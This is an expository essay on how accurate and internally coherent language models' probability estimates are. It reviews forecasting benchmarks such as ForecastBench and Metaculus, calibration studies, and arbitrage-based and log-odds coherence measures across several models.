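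Arkes and colleagues ask whether incoherence harms people. They searched the literature for "money pumps", in which someone with circular preferences keeps paying to swap one option for another, and found 107 articles but no example involving a real person. They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals, where people choose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other. Only four had tested whether the reversals cost anything, and in those experiments people soon learned to avoid them or to lose less. In one experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after the experimenters had exploited them for nine rounds. Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of harm. They received ten studies and thought only one worth a closer look, a study in which participants had placed bets that broke the conjunction rule.

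Most of this evidence concerns preferences rather than probabilities. It also comes from people who could learn from their losses, which a model answering in separate conversations may not be able to do. The paper itself notes that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none, since many researchers may have assumed there was harm and never looked for it.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) compared the coherence of people's probabilities with their accuracy. They asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer. The participants estimated how common the cancer is, how often the test detects it, how often the test correctly clears a healthy man, and how likely a man with a given result is to have cancer. The first three numbers determine the last, so the researchers could check whether each person's estimates were coherent. They also compared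 the estimates with the medical evidence. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was zero, and the economist with the most coherent estimates had the least accurate beliefs.

Someone can be perfectly consistent but wrong, for example by believing that a cancer test never makes a mistake and that a positive result therefore means the patient certainly has cancer.

The study doesn't contradict the accuracy theorem, because the theorem compares an incoherent economist with a corrected version of the same economist, while the correlation compares different economists, some of whom know more about the test than others. A well-informed person with slightly incoherent estimates can easily beat an ignorant person with coherent ones, just as Model A beats Model B. Coherent forecasters may or may not tend to be better informed in practice, but answers from 125 economists about one medical test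 aren't enough to settle that for language models.

### Is partial coherence worth having?

Arkes and colleagues also object that full coherence is often out of reach. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a billion possible combinations of outcomes, and a person's answers to questions about those combinations are coherent only if they all fit one probability distribution. Dragonevskiy notes that checking this is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. If only perfect coherence had value, there would be little reason to pursue it in people's or models' judgments.

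The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed that moving only part of the way to coherence also helps. If a forecaster moves from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55, the estimates are still incoherent because they sum to 1.10, but the total squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whatever happens, and the gambler's sure profit on the two tickets falls from 20 cents to 10. Every step along the straight line to the nearest coherent set reduces both the error and the sure profit.

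However, reducing incoherence doesn't always improve accuracy. Estimates of 0.10 for rain and 0.95 for no rain are less incoherent than 0.6 and 0.6, because they sum to 1.05 rather than 1.20. But if it rains, their total squared error is about 1.71, more than three times that of the second pair. So we can't conclude that one model is more accurate than another just because its estimates are closer to coherent.

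Dragonevskiy adds that a forecaster can gain by enforcing only some of the rules of probability. The derivation above works for any set of estimates that includes every possible outcome and every point on the line between any two of its members, so *c* need not be fully coherent. The estimates that satisfy a few chosen rules, such as the one for complements, form such a set. Moving to the nearest of them therefore reduces the total squared error in every outcome, even if other contradictions remain.

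Konek accepts that partial coherence is valuable but doubts that smaller Dutch books are the reason. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, and so equally safe from Dutch books, but only the forecaster's probabilities are a good guide to action. He would judge estimates by how good the choices they lead to are across many possible decisions, which proper scoring rules can also measure. He argues that if the scoring rule for accuracy and the one for good choices are similar enough, some way of moving towards coherence is sure to improve both.

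## How accurate are current models' individual estimates?

The best AI forecasting systems now predict public events about as well as the best human forecasters. But most people who want a probability ask an ordinary chatbot, and many ask about their own lives, which forecasting tournaments don't cover.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test with questions about events that haven't happened yet. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and similar websites. On a prediction market, people trade tickets like the ones in de Finetti's definition of belief, so a ticket's price shows how likely the traders think the event is.

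ForecastBench reports accuracy on the Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25 and therefore an index of 50, which Epoch AI, another research group, describes as the level of an uninformed guess.

ForecastBench compares models with a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses the median of the group's answers to each question, which is a demanding standard because a crowd is typically more accurate than its individual members (*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, 2025).

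In October 2025, the superforecasters were still more accurate than every model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). By July 2026 their lead had almost gone, and the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from them, including entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final number. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

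Around then, the superforecasters still ranked first overall with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. On the market questions alone, Cassi's system has overtaken them, scoring 76.6 to their 75.6 on 11 August 2026, according to public data reported in Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026).

AI systems passed the general public earlier. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the public's median forecast once ranked second, behind only the superforecasters, but had dropped to 22nd by October 2025. About twenty AI entries were therefore ahead of it.

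The comparison with superforecasters has a serious weakness. Thirty-nine of them answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters had little time to answer many questions, and that AI developers now know the form of the generated questions. A superforecaster points out in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that with so many AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

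Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Adjusting for harder questions

To allow for differences in difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's on each market question. Dominus gives the figures for the 57 of the superforecasters' market questions that have resolved:

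Superforecasters' Brier score: 0.0830

Market's Brier score on the same questions: 0.1003

Difference: −0.0173

The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on the questions they answered, even though their raw score of 0.0830 is worse than the market's average of 0.0769 across all the market questions in the test. Subtracting that margin from the market's average gives 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, which converts to their index of 75.6.

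With this method, an index from one month is not comparable with an index from another. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. The newer questions were harder for the market, which raised the average that ForecastBench adds back.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 AI systems, or bots, forecast on 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then compared the combined forecasts of ten leading bots with those of the professionals.

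*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's score in six of these tournaments. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
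| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear progress for a year and then almost closed the gap. Individual professionals still have an edge, but it is shrinking. Metaculus found that nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, while four of the ten did so in the summer.

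Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of system. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots in the summer tournament instead of just the top ten, the combined score fell to −12.08.

Bots have also done well in a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing bots, but he compares these results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that bots are equal to human forecasters.

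Ordinary models are further behind. Metaculus enters its own bots, which all give a model the same simple instructions and a summary of recent news. In the spring, only one of these bots, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, reached the top 20. As of May 2026, ordinary models were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus users' combined forecast but were still well short of the professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

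Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. If so, a good chatbot at the end of 2026 can forecast public events about as well as those systems did in mid-2026, at least if it also looks up the news.

### How much of the score comes from the market price?

ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price with each market question, so they could submit that price as their forecast. Dominus calculated the score this would get and compared it with the scores of actual forecasters.

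| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Answering 50% to everything | 50 |

ForecastBench's own models score more than 16 points higher when they are shown the market price, but they would score even higher if they copied it. Without the price, they do barely better than someone who answers 50% every time. They also lack the search tools that the specialised systems have.

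Few of the other entries add any information to the market price either. Of 527 forecasters, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

This matters for personal questions because no market sets a price on whether a particular person will lose their job. A chatbot has to estimate that probability without a market price, as the models that scored 51.5 did. That score is a median over 30 runs, so the best current models may do better, but they won't have the market prices that produce the higher scores in the table.

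### Confidence in factual answers

Models also estimate the probability that their own answers to factual questions are right. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested these estimates in 15 models using 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 each of four kinds: puzzles about moving objects, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The researchers kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training.

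Each model chose one of four answers and stated the probability that its answer was right. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, about the same as a model that was completely certain of every answer and wrong on 37% of them.

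The researchers conclude that the model with the most right answers was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got the most right, at 82.7%, but they name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. The two models' Brier scores are the same to three decimal places, however, so this comparison is weak evidence for their conclusion.

A human volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got only 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as Gemini's. Someone who answers a share *s* of the questions correctly and states *s* as their confidence on every question gets a Brier score of *s*(1 − *s*), which would be 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. Varying their confidence between questions lowered the volunteer's score by about half and Gemini's by little more than a quarter. One volunteer can't represent people in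 general, but the result shows how much well-judged confidence can make up for knowing less.

Models were sometimes underconfident. On questions that only someone who was present could answer, the stronger models tended to give 25% confidence even though they picked the right answer far more often than that. Copyright also affected the scores, because some OpenAI and older Gemini models refused to quote words from books, and the researchers counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

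In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) analysed 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. The probabilities the models stated were systematically biased and had little connection with whether the answers were right. The best calibrated measure of confidence was how often a model's repeated answers to the same question agreed.

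Training a model to follow instructions tends to push nearly all the token probability onto one option, so the model looks certain even when it is wrong. In some models, reasoning before answering seemed to reduce this effect.

The two studies tested different models, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Müller and colleagues used models that anyone can download, which are generally less capable than the leading commercial ones. ConfidenceBench also found that the larger model in a family was consistently better than the smaller one released with it. A stated confidence of 80% may therefore be informative from one model and nearly useless from another.

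### Models that may already know the outcome

ForecastBench and Metaculus use questions about future events so that models can't recall the outcomes, but this means forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. ForecastBench ranks a new system only after 50 days, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that a reliable estimate takes about that long.

The company FutureSearch gets results faster by using events that have already happened. Its test, described in Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, has 1,907 questions with known outcomes, which AI systems research in a frozen copy of the internet that doesn't contain the answers. A model's training text must also end before the events, so that the model hasn't already learned the outcomes.

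With a new model, it is hard to guarantee that the outcomes were not in its training text. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate model on the test, but its training text ran to May 2026 and the questions cover May and June. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that several checks found no sign that the model remembered the outcomes, but the company still treats this result as more provisional than the others.

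Confidence tests have the same weakness when their questions are public. Some of the question sets that Müller and colleagues used date from 2017 and 2018, so the models' training data may include the answers. High confidence on such a question could show only that the model memorized the answer.

### Small gaps between forecasters

Most of these tests have too few questions to rank the leaders. In the spring tournament, the professionals led the bots by 1.25 points, with a margin of error of 3.62 points. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, Metaculus would have needed about 830 shared questions instead of 99 to bring it down to 1.25.

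The better forecaster can lose a small tournament. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* cites an estimate that a noisier forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time in a 50-question tournament, given a difference of 6.5% between them.

Human tournaments rarely produce enough questions to separate forecasters of similar accuracy. Good Judgment's professional superforecasters accumulated 554 resolved questions in eight years, according to FutureSearch. Even FutureSearch's comparison of nine AI agents on 1,430 questions was too small to separate four agents whose Brier scores were within 0.004 of one another.

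A Brier score gap of 0.004 can matter, because the score squares each error and so makes moderate errors look small. A forecaster whose estimates are all off by 0.06 from the true probabilities has an expected score only 0.0036 worse than a perfect forecaster's.

An error of that size can still reverse the earlier insurance decision, where the policy was worth buying if the probability of job loss was above 0.20. If the true probability is 0.22, models that answer 0.16 and 0.28 have the same expected Brier score but lead to opposite choices. So models with nearly equal scores, like those in Andrews and Sarkar's study of share returns, may still give quite different advice.

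### Questions that nobody can score

Suppose someone asks a model whether their profession will still exist in ten years. We can't score the answer for ten years, and by then the model will be long out of date.

Testing the model on old questions doesn't help. A ten-year forecast with a known outcome would have to start in 2016, and, as FutureSearch points out, every current model has learned about the years since then from its training text, so it would be recalling what happened instead of forecasting it. A good record on questions that resolve within weeks or months is the best evidence available, but the model may be worse at judging slow changes than at predicting the next inflation figure.

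Other questions never resolve. Someone who wonders whether they would earn more in another city will find out only what they earn in the city they choose. Prediction markets have this problem too, and have to refund bets that depend on a condition that never comes true.

Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found models significantly less accurate on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. People face these conditional questions when they make decisions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

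The institute is now studying such forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a person's career. The game is simpler than real life, so a good forecasting score in it would be only preliminary evidence about real decisions.

### One person's question

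An average score can hide large differences between subjects. Alexander notes that both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and it has since done so. One such miss doesn't show that the 5% forecast was wrong, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that these forecasters are poorly calibrated on AI progress.

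Easy questions can also improve the average. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so traders already consider them nearly settled. If the market's Brier score on these were 0.02, its score on the rest would have to be about 0.13 to produce its overall average of about 0.077. Someone who asks a model for help with a difficult decision is more likely to have a question that isn't nearly settled.

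The model may also lack the facts that matter most. Suppose half the workers in an occupation have a 2% chance of losing their job this year, and the other half, whose employers are in trouble, have an 18% chance. A model given only the occupation estimates 10% for everyone. That estimate is calibrated over many workers but wrong by eight percentage points for each one.

This hardly affects the Brier score. Answering 10% for every worker gives an average score of 0.0900, while giving each worker their true chance gives 0.0836. A worker who knows their employer has stopped paying its suppliers has better information than the model and should include it in the question.

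## How can one test score accuracy and coherence separately?

We can check coherence even on questions whose outcomes won't be known for years. To score accuracy as well, a test needs logically related questions with known outcomes or true probabilities.

### Checking answers against each other

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a way to find a model's mistakes when nobody knows the right answer. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. No person can tell whether it has judged a position correctly, but a position without pawns must be worth the same after you rotate the board. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When the researchers rotated random positions without pawns, its rating changed by more than 0.1 in 3.8% of them.

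They then applied the same idea to forecasts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, using 380 questions and four consistency checks. The probabilities that women will and won't hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 must sum to one. Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. The predicted number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall as the date moves later. Finally, under Bayes' rule, the probability of event B times the probability of event A given B must equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A, because both products are the probability that A and B both happen.

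GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to more than 0.2 above or below one in 52.6% of pairs, compared with only 10.9% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 did little better than the older model on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A|B)P(B) to equal P(B|A)P(A). The two products differed by more than 0.04 in 58.8% of cases for GPT-4 and 68.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone who ran only the complement check would have thought the problem nearly solved. Fluri and colleagues also asked the same question four times in the same words and found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations.

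Checking each rule separately doesn't produce one score, because it isn't obvious whether missing the complement rule by 0.1 is better or worse than missing Bayes' rule by 0.1. Estimates can also pass every check on pairs and still not fit any probability distribution, as in the bag of balls example.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar's measure solves both problems because it scores all the estimates together with one number. Their questions concern a share's return on the next trading day. They divide this return by the standard deviation of the share's recent daily returns, which describes how much the share usually moves, and sort the result into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above.

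These four ranges are the atoms, and every event is a combination of them, such as "between −1 and 1". There are 14 such events, excluding the impossible and certain events. The model estimates the probability of each event, and each estimate becomes the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens.

Write *p*ᵢ for the model's estimate for event *i*. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if atom *j* belongs to event *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. A gambler buys *b*ᵢ tickets on event *i*, where a negative number means selling. If atom *j* turns out to be the true one, the gambler gains *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) on that event. The arbitrage profit is

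max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the gambler's total gain if atom *j* occurs. The minimum over atoms is the gambler's gain in the worst case, and the maximum is the largest worst-case gain the gambler can get by choosing the bets. The total stake is limited because a gambler with any sure profit could otherwise increase that profit without bound by scaling up the bets.

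A computer can find the answer with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity when the goal and all the limits are sums of multiples of the unknowns. Here it finds the largest number *t* such that the gambler gains at least *t* in every atom.

One of Andrews and Sarkar's examples comes down to three of the 14 estimates:

| Event | Model's estimate |
|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
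| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two should add up to the third, but their sum, 0.7833, is too low. So the gambler buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The purchases cost 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the gambler collects a third on one of the narrow tickets and pays out a third on the wide one. If it falls anywhere else, no ticket pays. Either way, the gambler keeps the difference of about 0.011.

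The model had seen the share's returns for the previous 60 days, and its three estimates equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 to four decimal places. It may have made the mistake by counting how many past returns fell in each range and getting one count wrong by two days.

The profit of 0.011 is also the distance from the model's estimates to the nearest coherent set, if distance means the largest gap for any one event. Raising the first two estimates by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are coherent apart from rounding. No smaller change would be enough, because the three changes together must make up a shortfall of 0.0334.

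To see why the profit always equals the distance, suppose an opponent names a probability distribution and the gambler sees it before betting. The gambler does best by putting the whole stake on the event where the model's estimate is furthest from the probability under that distribution, which earns exactly that gap on average. The opponent therefore names the distribution whose largest gap is smallest, and this gap is the distance to the nearest coherent set of estimates. In the real problem the gambler bets first, but the minimax theorem shows that the order does not change the result.

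Measuring incoherence by guaranteed loss is older than language models. Dragonevskiy traces it to the statistician Mark Schervish and his colleagues, and notes that De Bona and Finger showed in 2015 that measures based on distance coincide with those based on Dutch books.

By de Finetti's theorem, a profit of zero means that the estimates are coherent. Andrews stresses that no test could establish more from the same answers, because the linear program covers everything the rules of probability imply about these events. Comparing the same 14 estimates with the next day's return then gives a Brier score, so each model gets separate scores for coherence and accuracy.

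### Questions with a known true probability

A single day's return is weak evidence of whether an estimate of 0.40 was good. To measure the error in an individual estimate, researchers need the true probability, which they can get by inventing the situation in the question.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invent kinds of protein and experiments that help tell them apart. Because they set the probabilities behind these experiments, they can work out how likely each kind is after any series of results. They score a model's answer by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct one, which is the average of log(correct probability ÷ model's probability), weighted by the correct probabilities. The divergence is especially large when a model nearly rules out something the evidence still allows. If the correct probabilities for two kinds are 0.9 and 0.1, an answer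 of 0.99 and 0.01 has a divergence almost five times that of 0.81 and 0.19, although both are off by 0.09.

One study found that models generally broke Bayes' rule unless they could reason before answering, while modern reasoning models calculated the simpler cases exactly. To test coherence, the study looked for Dutch books in answers to ForecastBench questions, both in separate chats and within one chat. It tested accuracy and coherence separately but on different questions, so it can't show whether incoherent answers are also inaccurate.

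*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) scores the same answers for both accuracy and coherence. Its test uses the rule about cases, by which the estimates for a recession determined the overall chance of losing a job in the earlier example. The test is difficult because the model has to infer from records how likely each case is.

One item is about an invented textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Three news sources have reported on the plant, and the model sees how earlier reports turned out. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, but nobody says which source is which. One of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, reports that the plant won't close. The correct probabilities are:

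| Question | True probability |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the *Gazette* careful? | 0.258 |
| Is the *Gazette* careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the *Gazette* is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the *Gazette* is careless? | 0.374 |

The last four determine the first, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The model answers each of the five questions in a separate call, without access to its other answers. Potash then compares the model's direct answer to the first question with the answer calculated from its other four.

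He measures the gap between them in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the gap is

gap = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of the composed answer.

Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Closer to 0% or 100%, the same gap is fewer percentage points, so the gap between 1% and 2% is about as large as the gap between 33% and 50%. The error of the direct answer is its distance from the truth on the same scale.

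Two invented models show how the scores can disagree on the textile plant:

| Direct answer | Composed answer | Gap | Error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.307 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.61 |

The second model is perfectly coherent on this rule and has three times the error.

Other items ask which of three faults a machine has, or whether a chain of claims is true. The chains come from HoVer, a collection of factual claims, with invented names replacing the real ones so that models can't answer from memory. Most kinds of item come in two versions, one that states every probability and one that uses words such as "usually". In the second version, a model's error partly reflects how it turns those words into numbers. Coherence doesn't depend on that, because the test compares the model's estimates with each other.

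The last group of items is about causes. In one, a lab has tested 500 batteries, and 59.8% of those charged slowly kept most of their capacity. But technicians used slow charging mainly on batteries from a newer production line, which lasted longer anyway. To find what this percentage would be if the lab charged every battery slowly, a model has to average the success rates of slow charging on each line, weighted by the line's share of all the batteries. The answer is 52.6%.

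### Noise and persistent incoherence

A gap between the direct and the composed answer doesn't prove that a model's judgments conflict, because its answers may just vary with the wording. To check for this, Potash asked a subset of the questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

Suppose two models produced these gaps on a typical question:

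| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Second model | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

The gaps vary by the same amount in both rows, but they scatter around zero only for the first model. The second model's incoherence is persistent, since its direct answer is higher than its composed answer however the question is worded.

Potash estimates the two components as follows:

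noise² = the variance of the three gaps, averaged over questions

persistent gap² = the square of the mean gap, averaged over questions, − noise²/3

The subtraction is necessary because the mean of three noisy gaps is rarely zero, even for a model with no persistent incoherence. In the example, the variance of the gaps is (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.07 for both models, so the noise is the square root of 0.07, or 0.26. The second model's persistent gap is the square root of 0.16 − 0.07/3, or 0.37. For the first model, the subtraction gives a negative number, which counts as zero.

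For example, GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean gap, 0.26, and similar noise, 0.53 and 0.50. But GLM's persistent gap was 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25), while Gemini's was 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40). This is good evidence that Gemini's judgments really conflict, whereas GLM's gaps could all be noise. The evidence that the two models differ is weaker, because their intervals overlap a good deal.

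If GLM's problem is mostly noise, asking it several times and averaging the answers should help. This would help less with Gemini, because its conflict would remain in the average. Potash is thinking of designs such as Scientist AI, a project of the organisation LawZero, which can answer a question by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence. Persistent errors in the parts of that average would carry over into the final answer.

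### Results for seven models

Potash compared the models on 1,590 prompts each. All figures except the last column are in log-odds.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Noise | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
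| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Their direct and composed answers differed by less than two percentage points on average, compared with six for Claude Haiku 5.5. Both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

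The models rank differently on the two scores. Haiku was the least coherent, while Gemini was the least accurate. GLM and Gemini had equal mean gaps, but Gemini's error was nearly twice GLM's.

Four models had a persistent gap that was clearly above zero: Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, to a small degree, GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its mean gap because the persistent gap uses squares, which give more weight to large misses. DeepSeek's answers fitted together almost exactly on most items but were badly off on a few.

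A fixed correction wouldn't repair this, because in every model with a clear persistent gap, most of the gap varied from one item to the next. Haiku's direct answers did tend to be higher than its composed ones, and Gemini's tended to be lower.

All seven models were nearly coherent when the records stated every probability and the problem was a short calculation. Six of the seven also had small mean gaps, of 0.11 or less, when the only difficulty was diagnosing a fault from vague words such as "usually". The gaps were largest on items that combined vague wording with a chain of linked claims, where Gemini's mean gap was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80.

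On the battery questions, the models' answers matched their own calculations almost perfectly. The only real exceptions were two answers to one item, in which DeepSeek and GLM gave the raw success rate for one way of charging. Both answered the item's other parts correctly.

### Does more reasoning help?

Models that reasoned more before answering weren't more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, while DeepSeek, which ranked third, wrote more than 30 times as much as either. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

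A hard question may cause both longer reasoning and a larger gap, so comparing different questions within one model also can't show whether longer reasoning helps. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same question. If longer reasoning helped, the wording that led to longer reasoning should have had a smaller gap. The correlations between reasoning length and gap ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and none could be distinguished from zero.

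Potash didn't switch reasoning off, so the result concerns only somewhat more or less reasoning on the same question and doesn't show that reasoning is useless. Filbry and colleagues found a large difference between models with reasoning and models without it.

### Does a large gap reveal a wrong answer?

Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors. The rank correlation between gap and error, which is 1 when the two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had a mean error 2.2 to 4.8 times that of answers with a gap of 0.1 or less.

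The gap between the direct answer and the composed one can't be larger than the sum of their errors. If the gap is 0.5, at least one of the two answers must be off by 0.25 or more.

The arithmetic alone can produce a sizeable correlation between the gap and the direct answer's error. If the direct and composed answers had unrelated errors that followed the same bell curve, the rank correlation would be about 0.37. The errors are probably related, because both answers come from the same model and the same records, and that would reduce the correlation the arithmetic produces. But Haiku's 0.40 is too close to 0.37 to be much evidence of anything beyond the arithmetic.

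A user can measure the gap without knowing the truth, and a large gap is a sound reason to doubt an answer, whether or not the correlation is mechanical. A small gap is much weaker evidence that an answer is accurate. Even when the gap was 0.1 or less, the mean error ranged from 0.21 for GLM to 0.41 for Gemini, and an error of 0.41 near 50% is about ten percentage points.

The gap also doesn't show which answer to replace. When a model's answers conflicted badly, the composed one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Across all the questions, no model's composed answer was closer more than half the time.

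The estimates of persistent incoherence come from only 57 items, and the models didn't all run at the same reasoning setting. Language models rewrote and checked the chains of claims, so some of the "true" probabilities for those chains may be wrong, although that wouldn't affect the coherence scores.

### Rounding

Models tend to give their confidence in round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined two open models as they wrote a confidence from 0 to 100, and found that multiples of five received 92% of the token probability in one and 94% in the other. It also found that three values made up 83% of the confidence scores GPT-5.2 gave on a test of general knowledge.

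Rounding can make coherent estimates incoherent. Suppose a model estimates a probability of 0.12 for each of two separate ranges and 0.24 for the two combined. If it rounds to the nearest 0.05, it answers 0.10, 0.10 and 0.25, and a gambler can guarantee a profit of 0.05/3, or about 0.017. This profit is larger than the one in the example about share returns.

Andrews and Sarkar ask models for four decimal places, so rounding can add at most 0.00005 to the profit. If a test accepts whole percentages or multiples of five percent, its coherence score needs a much larger allowance for rounding.

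### Estimates near 0 or 1

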